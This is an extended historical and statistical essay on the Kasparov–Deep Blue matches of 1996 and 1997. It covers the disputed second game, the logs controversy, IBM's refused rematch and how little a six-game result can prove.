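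Doubling the speed added less than half a step of look-ahead, since each step multiplies the work at least sixfold. Sadler reports that the team instead spent most of its effort on how the machine scored positions. The new chip took account of about 8,000 features of a position, up from 6,400. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, their 1997 article for a computer chess journal, that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 on testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge. The team also wrote software to tune the scoring automatically and to let Benjamin analyse positions with a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior.

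For the first moves of a game, the machine had an ordinary opening book of a few thousand positions and an "extended book", which summarized 700,000 grandmaster games. If strong players had often chosen a move and done well with it, the extended book raised that move's score by up to half a pawn, though the search could still choose another. In the second game of 1996, a configuration error left the machine without its ordinary book, but the extended book kept it on established lines until move 13.

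### Philadelphia, 1996

After losing the first game, Kasparov studied the machine's play for weaknesses. He won the second game in a long endgame, with three connected passed pawns against one. (A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far side of the board, where it becomes a queen.) The next two games were draws, which left the score at 2–2.

In the fifth game of the 1996 match, Kasparov had Black and offered a draw on move 23. Deep Blue's team declined, and Kasparov won the game, the only win for Black in either match. A draw would have kept the match level with one game left, but the win put Kasparov ahead 3–2, and he could no longer lose the match. Part of the final margin was therefore due to the team's misjudgment rather than the engine's play.

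The sixth game was a model of anti-computer play. Kasparov avoided tactics and slowly advanced his pawns on one side of the board, taking squares away from Deep Blue's pieces. The machine had no useful plan and moved its pieces back and forth. By the end, its bishop and one of its rooks were stuck in a corner behind Kasparov's pawns, and it could do little except move its king. Deep Blue was a pawn ahead when its operators resigned, but its trapped pieces were worth very little.

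Schaeffer and Plaat write that, after the match, people generally thought Kasparov had grown stronger with each game and would have increased his lead if play had continued. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team later told Scientific American that even the single win had been very important to the team because it showed they were on the right track. According to Sadler's summary of *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov came to think he had given too much credit to his own play in the last two games and too little to the machine's mistakes.

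### New York, games 1 and 2

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points in the rematch. He had just scored 8½ out of 11 against elite opponents at Linares in Spain, and his rating had reached 2820, his highest so far. He planned to use the first few games to find out what the new machine could do, keeping the positions quiet so that its tactical skill would not decide the outcome.

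The plan worked in the first game. Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, which loses material by the usual count, and got passed pawns that Deep Blue could not stop. He kept all his pieces except pawns in his own half of the board. Deep Blue's last move reportedly came from a bug in which the program could not choose a move and fell back on a fail-safe. Schaeffer and Plaat report that later analysis found a draw for Deep Blue after the exchange of queens.

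In the second game Kasparov had Black and chose a closed line of the Ruy Lopez opening. Closed positions, in which locked pawns leave the pieces little room, were thought to favor humans over engines. Deep Blue played its first 17 moves from its opening book and came out with more space. It then built up pressure on one side of the board while Kasparov waited behind his pawns.

The critical moment came around move 36, when Deep Blue could have won two pawns by advancing its queen. Most engines of the time would have done so, but this would have given Kasparov time to advance a pawn and free the bishop stuck behind it. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns and then played 37.Be4 (White's 37th move, bishop to e4). The bishop blocked Kasparov's pawn from directly in front and left him with almost no active play. Kasparov found the move so unlike a computer's that he suspected a human had helped.

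Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation. Deep Blue searched for about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance. It first ranked the queen move highest, but the score for that move fell as a deeper search showed what Kasparov would get in return for the pawns. The bishop move kept White's gains without that drawback, and Deep Blue could search deep enough to find all of this.

Modern engines choose the same moves as Deep Blue, but their analysis makes the decision look less remarkable. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, a ChessBase article, Silver (2015) gave the position to Komodo 8, one of the strongest engines of its day. Komodo also chose the pawn exchange and rated White ahead by 0.84 pawns. It rated the queen move as good too, as long as White followed it with the same bishop move and did not rush to take the pawns. Kasparov reached a similar view in *Deep Thinking*, in passages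 quoted by Leto in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a 2017 forum discussion. The engine on his laptop preferred the bishop move within ten seconds, but only slightly. He added that within five years of the match, commercial engines on standard Intel servers could find all of Deep Blue's best moves.

### The resigned draw

Kasparov resigned the second game on move 45, when a white rook attacked his queen. He and nearly everyone watching believed he was lost. But one move earlier, Deep Blue had mistakenly answered a check by moving its king towards the centre instead of into the corner, where it would have been safer.

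The mistake gave Kasparov a chance to draw by repetition through perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. He could have moved his queen to e3 (45...Qe3, where the dots mark a move by Black), given up his bishop and attacked the exposed king. Kasparov saw the idea but dismissed it. He reasoned that computers were especially good at calculating checks, so a machine that had played this well would never have allowed such a draw.

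People following the game online found the move almost at once. Schaeffer and Plaat write that Kasparov's helpers waited to tell him until he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch the next day. Kasparov remembers hearing it on Fifth Avenue, on the way to lunch. In both accounts he was shaken. He had never resigned a drawn game before, and he could not understand how a machine that "played like God" had missed a simple repetition.

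The repetition was complicated and lay slightly beyond the depth that Deep Blue could search, whereas the consequences of the bishop move had been within it. Analysts in 1997 also had trouble. One computer found 47.h4, which seemed to win for White until further analysis showed that 47...h5 saved Black. During the third game, C.J. Tan of the Deep Blue team announced on stage that they had given the position to the machine. After several minutes it had rated the queen move a draw, The Independent reported.

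Analysis with stronger engines later cast doubt on that verdict, then supported it again. In 2007 an analyst using the engine Rybka found a line in which White escapes the checks and attacks Black's queen and rook at the same time. Ten years later, in the same forum discussion, MikeGL and Milos defended the draw. MikeGL reported that Stockfish 8 had found an improvement for Black in Rybka's line and rated the resulting position exactly level. Milos said that engines give White a large advantage at first, but that every line ends in a seven-piece endgame known to be drawn. One participant still insisted that White wins. No one has published a complete proof, but on balance the analysis strongly favours a draw. Kasparov would still have needed a long series of accurate moves, so his friends' news that he had missed a perpetual check made the draw sound easier than it was.

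A draw in this game would have made the match 3–3 if the other five games had gone the same way, but they might well have gone differently. Shortly after the match, Kasparov called this the decisive game and wrote that it had kept him from concentrating properly in the later ones. Twenty years later he wrote that the shame of resigning too early had made it nearly impossible to play.

### Three draws, one missed win

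Most accounts say that Kasparov had the advantage in each of the next three games and failed to convert it. Engine analysis supports this only for the fifth game.

He began the third game by moving a pawn one square (1.d3), a rare first move meant to take Deep Blue out of its opening book. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he quickly reached a dominating position and then sacrificed a pawn. He got compensation for the pawn, but the queens were soon traded and he had no serious chance of winning after that. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, an earlier article in the same ChessBase series, found no sign of a dominating position. Komodo rated the game close to level nearly throughout. The largest difference came on move 12, when Kasparov gave up an edge of about a third of a pawn with a slightly inaccurate knight move. Commentators had mocked one of Deep Blue's king moves as aimless, and Komodo would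 not have played it either, but it did no harm.

The fourth game was more dangerous for Deep Blue. The grandmaster John Nunn, who annotated the match for ChessBase, repeatedly criticized the machine for playing without a plan and for advancing the pawns in front of its own king. Kasparov got a strong position but ran short of time and exchanged into a rook-and-pawn endgame that many people thought was winning for him. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that Kasparov had missed at least one win, and in 1998 Nunn believed he had found one, a pawn advance on move 51.

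Komodo's analysis refuted it, because White can hold the draw with a rook move (52.Rh6). The game log that IBM published shows the pawn advance as Deep Blue's predicted move and 52.Rh6 as its planned reply. Komodo's analysis also refuted Nunn's other suggested wins, and it supported one of the pawn moves that Nunn had called ugly, but not the next one. None of the wins that people had pointed to holds up, though this doesn't prove that the game contained no win.

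Kasparov did miss a win in the fifth game. Deep Blue offered an exchange of queens on move 29 that left it in a lost endgame. But on move 44 Kasparov brought his knight back to support a pawn close to becoming a queen. Deep Blue let the pawn run and used its rook and knight to threaten his king. By the end he could make a new queen, but Deep Blue would then have checked his king endlessly, so the players agreed to a draw.

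*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2015), the last article on the games, showed that the winning move was a rook check (44.Rg7+). The Komodo engine evaluated White as 1.17 pawns ahead after the check, and the lead grew to several pawns when Silver followed the lines further. Nunn had suspected that a rook move was better but had not found the right one. Deep Blue had missed it too. Its log shows a different knight move as the predicted reply and an almost level evaluation.

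With one game left, the score was 2½–2½. Silver thought Kasparov had been the better player overall, though by much less than the year before. The Independent's chess columnist thought Deep Blue had not played well enough in the first five games to threaten Kasparov seriously, but that its mix of "mindlessness and brilliancy" had made him very uncomfortable.

### Game 6

Kasparov had Black in the last game and chose the Caro-Kann Defence, a solid opening that he rarely played. After six moves, one of Deep Blue's knights stood on g5, in Kasparov's half of the board. Black usually brings out a bishop here (7...Bd6) and attacks the knight with a pawn one move later. Kasparov attacked it immediately (7...h6).

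That allowed a sacrifice that strong players already knew. Instead of retreating its knight, Deep Blue used it to take a pawn on e6 (8.Nxe6), giving up a piece worth about three pawns for a single pawn. When Black takes the knight, a white bishop gives check and forces the king to move, so it can no longer castle, the move that normally brings a king to safety. Black's pieces then get in each other's way. Kasparov delayed taking the knight by one move, which Silver counts as a second blunder. He later had to give up his queen for a rook and a bishop, and he resigned on move 19, after 62 minutes, according to Fine's *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*.

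There are two explanations for his seventh move.

| Explanation | Who gave it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov mixed up the order of two moves | Schaeffer and Plaat | 1997 |
| Kasparov deliberately gambled that the machine would not sacrifice | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chip designer, in *Behind Deep Blue* | 2002 |
| The same | Kasparov, in an interview with ChessBase | January 2018 |

Schaeffer and Plaat based their explanation on the standard move order and on the horror on Kasparov's face. He had not yet commented on the move when they wrote. They thought it unlikely that he had prepared an answer to the sacrifice, since Deep Blue had beaten him so easily.

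Hsu's version could be true even if Kasparov had no good answer to the sacrifice. *Behind Deep Blue*, a 2002 Slashdot article on the book, says that other engines of the time, and even the 1996 Deep Blue, could very possibly have lost as White after the sacrifice. White's compensation for the knight was long-term pressure, which those engines judged badly. Kasparov could therefore expect to do well if the machine took the pawn and played the attack poorly, or to gain time if the knight retreated. Cape Argus, citing the book, also reports that the move was part of his preparation.

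Kasparov's own account is similar. In the interview, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he said he knew the sacrifice was very strong but expected Deep Blue to retreat, because machines did not give up a piece for a pawn without a concrete gain in sight. When Deep Blue took the pawn immediately, he concluded "to my horror" that its team had already put the move in.

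Kasparov was more likely gambling than making a beginner's slip. Hsu suggested this long before Kasparov did, and he had no reason to make Kasparov look better. Kasparov's own account would not be enough by itself, because he gave it more than twenty years after the match and a failed gamble is less embarrassing than a slip. But he knew the opening well, having played it as White against Gata Kamsky in 1994 and Vladimir Epishin in 1995. The horror on his face is also consistent with a gamble, since he would have looked the same on seeing the knight take the pawn.

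If Kasparov was gambling, he understood how engines of the time calculated but misjudged what was in Deep Blue's opening book. The game followed earlier ones until his 11th move, so Deep Blue had to find only its last eight moves without a precedent.

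## Disputed conditions in 1997 and the refused rematch

Kasparov had to guess what was in Deep Blue's opening book because he had never seen a game played by the 1997 machine. After the match he complained about this, about IBM's control of the event and about its unwillingness to show him how the machine had chosen its moves. But he also wrote, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions," in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay in Time magazine of 26 May 1997.

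Kasparov agreed to the terms, so the result stands. The terms may still have favoured one side, and if they did, the score is a less reliable measure of strength.

### No games to study

Grandmasters prepare for a match by studying the opponent's recent games. Deep Blue's team had hundreds of Kasparov's games and designed the opening book around them. Kasparov had the six games from Philadelphia, but Case (2003) points out in *Grand Challenge in Chip Design*, a review of Hsu's book, that IBM had completely rebuilt the machine since then. Deep Blue Junior had toured the country playing exhibition games, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, but it was a much smaller machine.

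Hsu defended the secrecy in a talk that Price (1998), who attended, described in a newsgroup post, *Deep Blue -- Part II*. By Price's account, the team had nothing to release before the Philadelphia match because it first assembled the machine two weeks before play began. Before the New York match, it had working chips for almost half a year but decided against releasing any games. The team judged a request by whether Kasparov would become a "laughingstock" for making it to a human challenger for the title, and nobody would expect Anand, then the world number two, to hand over his training games. Price found this the strangest argument in the talk.

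The comparison holds for training games but leaves out public ones. A human challenger earns a title match by playing well in public, so Kasparov would have had plenty of recent games by Anand without asking for any. Hsu said Kasparov could have studied the games of Deep Thought, the earlier machine. Price asked whether a game that Deep Thought lost to Fritz in 1995 would have helped, and Hsu answered that Anand's play had also changed since his youth.

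There may not have been many proper games to release. Benjamin, the team's grandmaster, trained mostly against Deep Blue Junior. When he fell behind, he took back moves and tried others until he found a weakness and reached a winning position. The team then adjusted the program to avoid the same mistake. Price admits that Kasparov might have learned much more from records of these sessions than from ordinary games. IBM could still have arranged a few ordinary games against a neutral opponent and published those.

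It is hard to say how much the secrecy hurt Kasparov. He won the first game, when he knew least about the machine, and lost two of the next five. But he had planned to use the first few games to learn what it could do, and a six-game match left little time for that. Schaeffer and Plaat put more of the blame on his preparation, because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial chess engines.

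Kasparov also seems to have missed a published analysis of the sixth game's position. Gennadi Timoshenko, his former assistant, had reached it in October 1996, in a match against Fritz and a human partner. Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, his chess column in the Spectator, points out that Timoshenko published his analysis in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association two months before the New York match. Timoshenko thought Black could defend after the knight sacrifice. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalled that IBM's team had examined the same position about two months before the match and found that Deep Blue already preferred White. Kasparov, by contrast, was relying on how engines in general behaved.

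### IBM as opponent and host

Kasparov wrote that IBM was "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". IBM put up the $1.1 million prize fund and ran the site, a Manhattan office tower where the games took place on the 35th floor. He complained of a hostile atmosphere and said IBM had arranged the venue for the machine's convenience, with air-conditioning systems and dozens of attendants.

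The term "arbitrator" needs some qualification, because IBM paid all the supposedly impartial people at the match. Monty Newborn, a computer science professor at McGill University, was in charge of the umpires and the appeals board, according to Comeau's *On the scene with Deep Blue II*, a report in the university's newspaper. Schaeffer and Plaat mention the payments without doubting anyone's integrity, and add that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Newborn had organized that match too.

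The conflict of interest existed in both years, although Kasparov's silence in 1996 makes his complaint look like a loser's. IBM also had a large commercial interest in the result. It estimated that the 1996 match had brought $250 million worth of free publicity and the 1997 match $500 million, and its share price rose by more than $10 to a record. None of this shows that an official favoured IBM, and Kasparov's examples concerned the surroundings rather than any ruling, but it meant that the officials could do little to reassure anyone who already distrusted the company.

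The crowd was on Kasparov's side. The psychologist and chess editor Chabris wrote in *Brave New Chess World*, an article from just after the match, that some spectators booed the Deep Blue team after the fifth game, while Kasparov got a long standing ovation. But the spectators were watching on screens in a ground-floor auditorium. Kasparov pointed out that he was the only player at the board whom a bad atmosphere could affect. An independent organizer could have reduced the hostility, but any that remained could still have affected only him.

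### Changes between games

The team was free to alter the program between games, as it had done in Philadelphia. In a 1996 interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Scientific American asked whether changes made after the first game had led to the loss of the second. Campbell replied that they had not influenced the result.

People also change their play between games. Kasparov's helpers in New York included the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian and Frederic Friedel of ChessBase, and he varied his openings throughout the match. But a player keeps most of his habits and weaknesses after a night's work with a trainer, while a programmer can remove a weakness from an engine by changing a number. Kasparov had won in 1996 by finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and steering the games towards them. That method works less well if the team can correct each weakness as soon as he has exposed it.

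In 2005, Hsu described a change that shows how much one setting could affect Deep Blue's play. Shortly before the New York match, the team greatly increased the weight the program gave to king safety. Some scores then reached their upper limit, so the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad position from an extremely bad one. Hsu thought this explained some odd play in the first game. The emphasis on king safety also made Deep Blue keep attacking in the sixth game, when other engines would have taken back a pawn and given up the attack. The rules would also have allowed a change like this on any evening of the match.

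Kasparov's opponent was therefore a program together with the people who kept adjusting it. Hsu didn't see this as a flaw, because he thought of the match as a contest between people in different roles, one side performing and the other building a tool. On that view, the adjustments are part of the contest. Measuring the strength of the program alone would require forbidding them, or at least making the team declare them.

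### The accusation over game 2

Kasparov made his suspicions public on 6 May, after the third game. When someone asked whether people had intervened in Deep Blue's play during the second game, he recalled the illegal goal that Diego Maradona scored against England in 1986, which Maradona attributed to "the hand of God". Schaeffer and Plaat report that Campbell was livid.

Deep Blue had passed up two pawns and played the patient 37.Be4, and then it had allowed a draw that Kasparov considered easy to see. He thought he knew how computers played, and he could not believe that the same machine had done both. He had missed the draw himself, as Schaeffer and Plaat remark.

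Programmers found the combination less mysterious. An engine searches a position repeatedly, one step deeper each time, and checks whether the score of its best move so far stays within a narrow range. If the score drops below that range, the move "fails low", and the engine spends extra time searching for a better one. This happened to the tempting queen move, Qb6, which is why the machine thought for 15 minutes. The draw at the end was too deep for its search to find.

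The accounts differ about where this happened. Schaeffer and Plaat connect the long search with 37.Be4. According to Price, Hsu placed it one move earlier, when the program rejected Qb6 at the last minute in favour of the pawn exchange 36.axb5. White could have played Qb6 on either turn, so the two decisions would have been easy to confuse. Hsu's version is more specific and fits the game better, since Deep Blue first declined the material when it chose the pawn exchange.

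A failed search explains one or two moves, but Kasparov had been under pressure for most of the game. In his oral history, Hsu traced that pressure to Benjamin's advice about open files, which are columns of squares with no pawns on them. Beginners' books recommend putting rooks on open files, but both sides often then exchange their rooks there, after which controlling the file is worth little. Benjamin showed the programmers that it can be better to line up the pieces behind a pawn and keep the file closed until opening it suits you, and they built a bonus for this into the new chip. Deep Blue did this in the second game, and Kasparov could only wait for the file to open. He was right to see a grandmaster's idea in the play, but the programmers had added it months earlier by permitted means.

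### What the logs could show

Kasparov wanted to see Deep Blue's logs, the record of which moves it had considered and how it had scored them. IBM had good reason to withhold them during the match, since he could have used them to learn which moves the machine predicted and how it scored his positions. After the fifth game he asked, more reasonably, for the arbiter to seal the logs so that he could examine them later.

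After the match, IBM gave Kasparov the log of the second game. According to Chabris, Kasparov's spokesman said the log lacked the information they needed to reach a conclusion. Kasparov wrote in his Time essay that he was still waiting for the complete printouts. IBM later published logs on its website, and Silver used them in the ChessBase articles on the match.

The printouts started a new argument. Amir Ban, a chess programmer, took them to mean that the machine had analysed the pawn exchange for less than a second before playing it, which would be suspicious because a move typed in by an operator might leave the same trace. Hsu called this reading ridiculous. He said many chips had been examining the pawn exchange alongside the queen move, but the exchange reached the top of the list only when the program dropped the queen move.

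Hsu also admitted that the logs could prove little, because they were fairly basic and could not record what all the chips were doing. He did not know why the program had rejected the queen move so late, and the rules had not allowed him to use the terminal during the game to find out. The logs were therefore consistent with the team's explanation but did not confirm it. They also came from the accused team, which made them weaker evidence than a neutral observer's record would have been.

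The match's appeals committee found the accusation unfounded, and Chabris reports that almost all independent observers agreed. IBM was paying for the officials, so the committee's finding carries less weight.

The best evidence came years later from programs unrelated to IBM. Silver found that Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6, like Komodo, chose the pawn exchange. The accusation depended on the belief that no computer would choose such moves, and that belief was wrong. These results don't show what happened in the machine room in 1997, but no direct evidence supports the suspicion, and Deep Blue very probably chose the moves itself.

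At the press conference after the last game, Kasparov again hinted that IBM had cheated. In his Time essay two weeks later, he credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger" and suggested that the work might deserve a Nobel Prize. He now demanded that IBM explain how it had built something so flexible and release its scientific data. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, also objected to so much secrecy in a project that IBM called research. A year later, Hsu had published an article on the chip in a journal for chip designers, but he did not plan to write papers on how the program evaluated positions. He told Price that explaining its 8,000 adjustable features would take a massive book that only a handful of people wanted to read.

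### The demand for a rematch

In the same essay Kasparov challenged IBM to a third match and set out his terms.

| | New York, May 1997 | Kasparov's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 games in 9 days | 10 games in 20 days |
| Machine's games available beforehand | None by the new version | Logs of 10, played with his representative present |
| Organizer | IBM | Someone independent |
| Prize | $700,000 to the winner, $400,000 to the loser | Everything to the winner |

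Kasparov wanted to play that autumn, after a summer of rest and preparation. His terms would have addressed the lack of games to study and IBM's role as host. The team could still have changed the program between games, or between the ten sample games and the match, which could have made the samples misleading.

IBM did not commit to a rematch at first. In May, Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch* quoted Joe Hoane of the Deep Blue team as saying that "there are a lot of great chess players". By the beginning of October the company had refused. Its spokesperson compared the win to climbing Mount Everest and said it was time to move on. Keene had predicted the refusal and was looking forward to collecting several magnums of champagne he had won by betting on it.

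Kasparov was furious that IBM refused a rematch. He said that the score stood at one match each and that IBM was behaving like an investor who takes his profits and runs. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said the company had aimed to show that a computer could defeat the world champion in a match, and once it had done so, the researchers wanted to work on other important problems.

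Campbell also said that before the last game he had expected a drawn match, and then probably a rematch. IBM had come back after losing in 1996 and would probably have come back after a draw, but it ended the series after winning. When one side can stop whenever it likes and prefers to stop after winning, its win in the last match is weaker evidence than it looks. Kasparov's proposal of a fixed ten games would have removed that advantage, at least within the match.

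IBM's refusal is not good evidence that it expected to lose, although Keene thought many people would take it that way. A company that has just received publicity worth hundreds of millions of dollars from a win has little to gain from a second win and a lot to lose from a defeat, so it would be sensible to stop even if its machine was likely to win again.

IBM's refusal of a rematch made the result impossible to check, although no later game could have changed the score of the 1997 match. Deep Blue never competed again, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and IBM did not sell copies, so doubters had only the six games and some incomplete logs to examine. Anyone who questioned a result by Fritz or Rebel could buy the program and play it.

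In October 1997, Keene reported that IBM had assigned the machine to analysing financial and medical data, and according to *Behind Deep Blue* it stayed in operation for several years. These accounts contradict the common claim that IBM dismantled it straight after the match. A rematch in autumn 1997 was therefore still technically possible when IBM turned it down.

### Hsu's attempt outside IBM

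Hsu thought the team owed Kasparov a rematch and tried to arrange one himself. According to Slashdot, the epilogue of Hsu's book describes the attempt, which broke down publicly in January 2000. *Awaiting foreign flavours*, a Malaysian chess column (Quah, 2000), quotes at length from the open letter in which Hsu announced he was giving up.

Hsu left IBM in 1999, after spending more than a year and some of his own money to acquire the rights to the chess chip. His real purpose was to answer Kasparov's challenge, though officially he wanted to sell the chip commercially. He had in mind a single chess card for an ordinary PC, ready to play in 2001 or 2002, and he gave it a better than even chance against Kasparov. Late in 1999 he wrote to Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, to ask whether Kasparov was still interested and would put his title at stake.

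Hsu and Williams gave different accounts of what followed. Hsu said that Williams ruled out a title match, never clearly answered whether another kind was possible, and finally wrote that Kasparov "does not want to be involved in any way". Williams called Hsu's letter extraordinarily misleading. His reply, printed in *THE WEEK IN CHESS 271* (Crowther, 2000), quotes his 30 November message, which said that Kasparov would be happy to consider a challenge under the right circumstances. Those included substantial prize money. Hsu would also have to get a program running and establish it as the leading contender by playing many games with it, including against other programs.

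Hsu and Williams may have misunderstood each other. Hsu said his potential sponsors were interested only in a title match, so he drafted an open letter seeking others who would accept a non-title match. Williams took this as an attempt to raise money in Kasparov's name and refused permission. Hsu seems to have read that refusal as a refusal to play. In a short reply, Hsu conceded that Williams's first conditions had been reasonable and that mentioning a deadline had been a mistake.

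Whoever was more at fault, this match would not have repeated the one in New York. Hsu would have brought a new machine, which did not yet exist, and Williams complained that Hsu "behaved as if he was Deep Blue". Kasparov's terms had also changed. In 1997 he had offered to play for all or nothing to show that money was not the point, and had asked to see ten games in advance. Now his agent wanted a large purse and a public record of the machine's play against other opponents. The second requirement was sensible, since Deep Blue had lacked such a record.

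By 2005 Hsu considered the question closed. He said the press had lost interest in a result it had already reported, and Kasparov and Kramnik had since failed to beat programs running on PC-class machines.

### Verdicts on the match

Opinions in May 1997 depended on which question people were answering. In the New York Times article *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, Weber (1997) wrote that Deep Blue had unseated humanity "at least temporarily" as the finest chess player on the planet. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that the Deep Blue team had won the holy grail of computer chess, but when they asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human, they answered "No, at least not yet."

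They had two reasons for this. First, they believed that Kasparov had played better chess but failed to use his chances. Later engine analysis supports this much less strongly than they supposed, since it confirms only one missed win, in the fifth game. Second, they wrote that IBM had bought the right to play Kasparov rather than earned it. A human challenger would have had to beat several leading players in the Candidates matches, the last qualifying stage before a title match. Deep Blue had shown that it could compete with Kasparov, but nobody knew how it would do against, for instance, Karpov's quieter, more positional style.

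How IBM got the match does not affect how well the machine played. The lack of other opponents is a better objection, because an engine can be unusually easy or hard for a particular player. But Kasparov was the highest-rated player in the world, so a machine that matched him would probably have been competitive against most other players.

Chabris was the most generous to Deep Blue and thought its performance showed that it was "one of the greatest chess players of all time". A player can be among the greatest and still be slightly weaker than Kasparov, so this is closer to Schaeffer and Plaat's view than it sounds. Chabris also pointed out that Kasparov was still world champion, because the title had not been at stake.

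Kasparov said at the final press conference that Deep Blue had not proved anything and that he would tear it to pieces in future. He called for it to enter normal competition, including the Candidates tournament and a title match, under the same scrutiny as every other player. In his essay he estimated that he had played at half his capacity. Chabris thought that only politics, prejudice or IBM's own reluctance could keep Deep Blue out of international chess, and that autumn IBM decided not to enter it.

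Kasparov reanalyzed the games with modern engines while writing *Deep Thinking*. In a December 2016 podcast, he said he had come to respect the Deep Blue team more but to think less of the chess, both the machine's and his own. He added that modern engines would easily beat Deep Blue. In February 2026, on the thirtieth anniversary of the first Philadelphia game, National Public Radio reported in a headline that a supercomputer had beaten a human chess champion 30 years before, dating the event to the 1996 match, which Kasparov won.

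## What six games can prove

Deep Blue won the 1997 match, but whether the score shows that it was the stronger player is a statistical question that depends mostly on how few games were played.

### A lead of 58 points, give or take 200

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, or 58.3%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives Deep Blue a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.583/0.417), or 58 points. This is the best single estimate the six games can give, but it depends heavily on individual games. If Kasparov had drawn the second game instead of resigning, and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been zero. If he had also found the winning rook check in the fifth game, it would have been 58 points in his favour.

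The usual way to express this fragility is a 95% range, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true value in about 95 cases out of 100. Deep Blue averaged 0.583 points per game, so its two wins were each 0.417 above average, its three draws 0.083 below and its loss 0.583 below. The squares of these six distances average 0.118, and the square root of that, 0.34, is the standard deviation of a single game's score. A six-game average varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.34 divided by √6, or 0.14. Extending 1.96 times 0.14 on either side of Deep Blue's average gives a range of 0.31 to 0.86 points per game.

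In Elo terms, the machine was between 140 points weaker than Kasparov and about 310 points stronger. Kasparov was rated 2820, so that puts Deep Blue between 2680 and 3130. If anything, this range is too narrow, because six games give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. Student's t, a standard correction for small samples, widens it to between roughly 250 points weaker and 660 points stronger.

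### Matches between equals

A simple model, in which each game between equal players is two flips of a fair coin, shows how often luck alone would produce such a result. Two heads is a win for the machine, two tails is a win for Kasparov, and one of each is a draw. On average, half the games are drawn, as they were in New York. A six-game match is twelve flips, and the machine wins the match with seven or more heads. This happens in 1,586 of the 4,096 possible sequences, or 39%. Another 924 sequences, or 23%, have exactly six heads, which ties the match.

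When the players are unequal, the coin is biased. A machine rated 100 points below Kasparov has an expected score of 0.36 per game, so each flip has a 36% chance of coming up heads.

| Machine's true lead | Wins the match | Ties | Loses | Wins by exactly 3½–2½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 1% | 3% | 95% | 1% |
| −100 | 10% | 14% | 76% | 7% |
| 0 | 39% | 23% | 39% | 19% |
| +58 | 62% | 19% | 19% | 23% |
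| +100 | 76% | 14% | 10% | 21% |

After May 1997 it was hard to argue that Deep Blue was not in Kasparov's class, because a machine 200 points weaker than him would have won only about one such match in ninety. But a machine 100 points weaker would still have won one in ten, and one that really was 58 points stronger would have drawn or lost more than a third of the time.

The choice of draw rate makes little difference here. *Are the chess World Champions just lucky?* (Wilson, 2013), a two-part article by an economics student, reports that 66% of world championship games since 1966 were draws. At that rate, two equal players would each win 36% of six-game matches and tie the other 28%.

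Deep Blue would have needed to win 5–1 to rule out equal strength by the usual 5% standard. Two equal players produce a score at least that lopsided, in either direction, in 4% of matches, and 4½–1½ or worse in 15%. Wilson uses a looser 10% standard, which requires a score of 4–1, with play stopping once the match is decided. Kasparov's 4–2 win in 1996 meets neither standard, so anyone who dismisses the second match as too short to prove anything can't use the first as proof that Kasparov was better.

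### How many games would be enough

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many. For a score of 58.3% to differ significantly from 50%, the margin, 1.96 × 0.34/√n, must be below 0.083, which takes about 65 games. With the coin model's slightly larger standard deviation, 0.35, it takes 67 to 69. Ciarrochi (2006), in *table for detecting significant difference between two engines*, reached a similar figure by simulating 10,000 engine matches at each length. Over 75 games, an engine needed 58.6% to pass at the 5% level. Ciarrochi's test appears more lenient, since it counts lucky scores in one direction only, but it also assumes that only 32% of games are drawn, which makes results noisier.

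Draws matter more for this calculation than for the last one. A two-sided test needs about 94 games to confirm a 58-point lead if 32% of games are drawn, and 47 if 66% are. Even 65 or 70 games would be enough only if the machine scored at its true rate. It would do worse about half the time, and would need about 140 games to have a four-in-five chance of passing the test.

Kasparov's proposed rematch of ten games would therefore have helped less than it seemed.

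| Games | Example | Score needed at the 5% level | Chance that a player 58 points stronger wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | New York, 1997 | 5–1 | 62% |
| 10 | Kasparov's proposal | 7½–2½ | 70% |
| 14 | World title match, 2024 | 10–4 | 76% |
| 24 | Traditional title match | 16–8 | 85% |
| 68 | None | 40–28 | 97% |

Over ten games, a machine 100 points weaker would still have won the match 6% of the time, and one 58 points stronger would have had only a one-in-ten chance of reaching 7½ points. The ten-game match might have changed many people's minds, but the result would probably not have met a statistician's standard, whoever won.

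Title matches don't prove much more. The 2024 match was the best of 14 games, according to the prediction-market question *How many classical games will be needed*. Wilson proposes that a player 50 points stronger should win the title 90% of the time, and calculates that this takes 26 games plus a two-game tiebreak. Even that standard falls short of proof, because the weaker player would still win 10% of the time.

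No champion has played 65 games in one match. Karpov and Kasparov came closest in 1984–85, when FIDE's president stopped their match after five months and 48 games, citing exhaustion. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, and Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, calls even that a "scant" statistical sample. A very long match also changes what is being measured, because the human player tires.

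### Where the model is too simple

All these figures assume that the games were independent, but Kasparov said that the second game had damaged his play in the rest. Schaeffer and Plaat, who were there, describe him as supremely confident after the first game, angry after the third and dejected after the fourth, when the score was still level.

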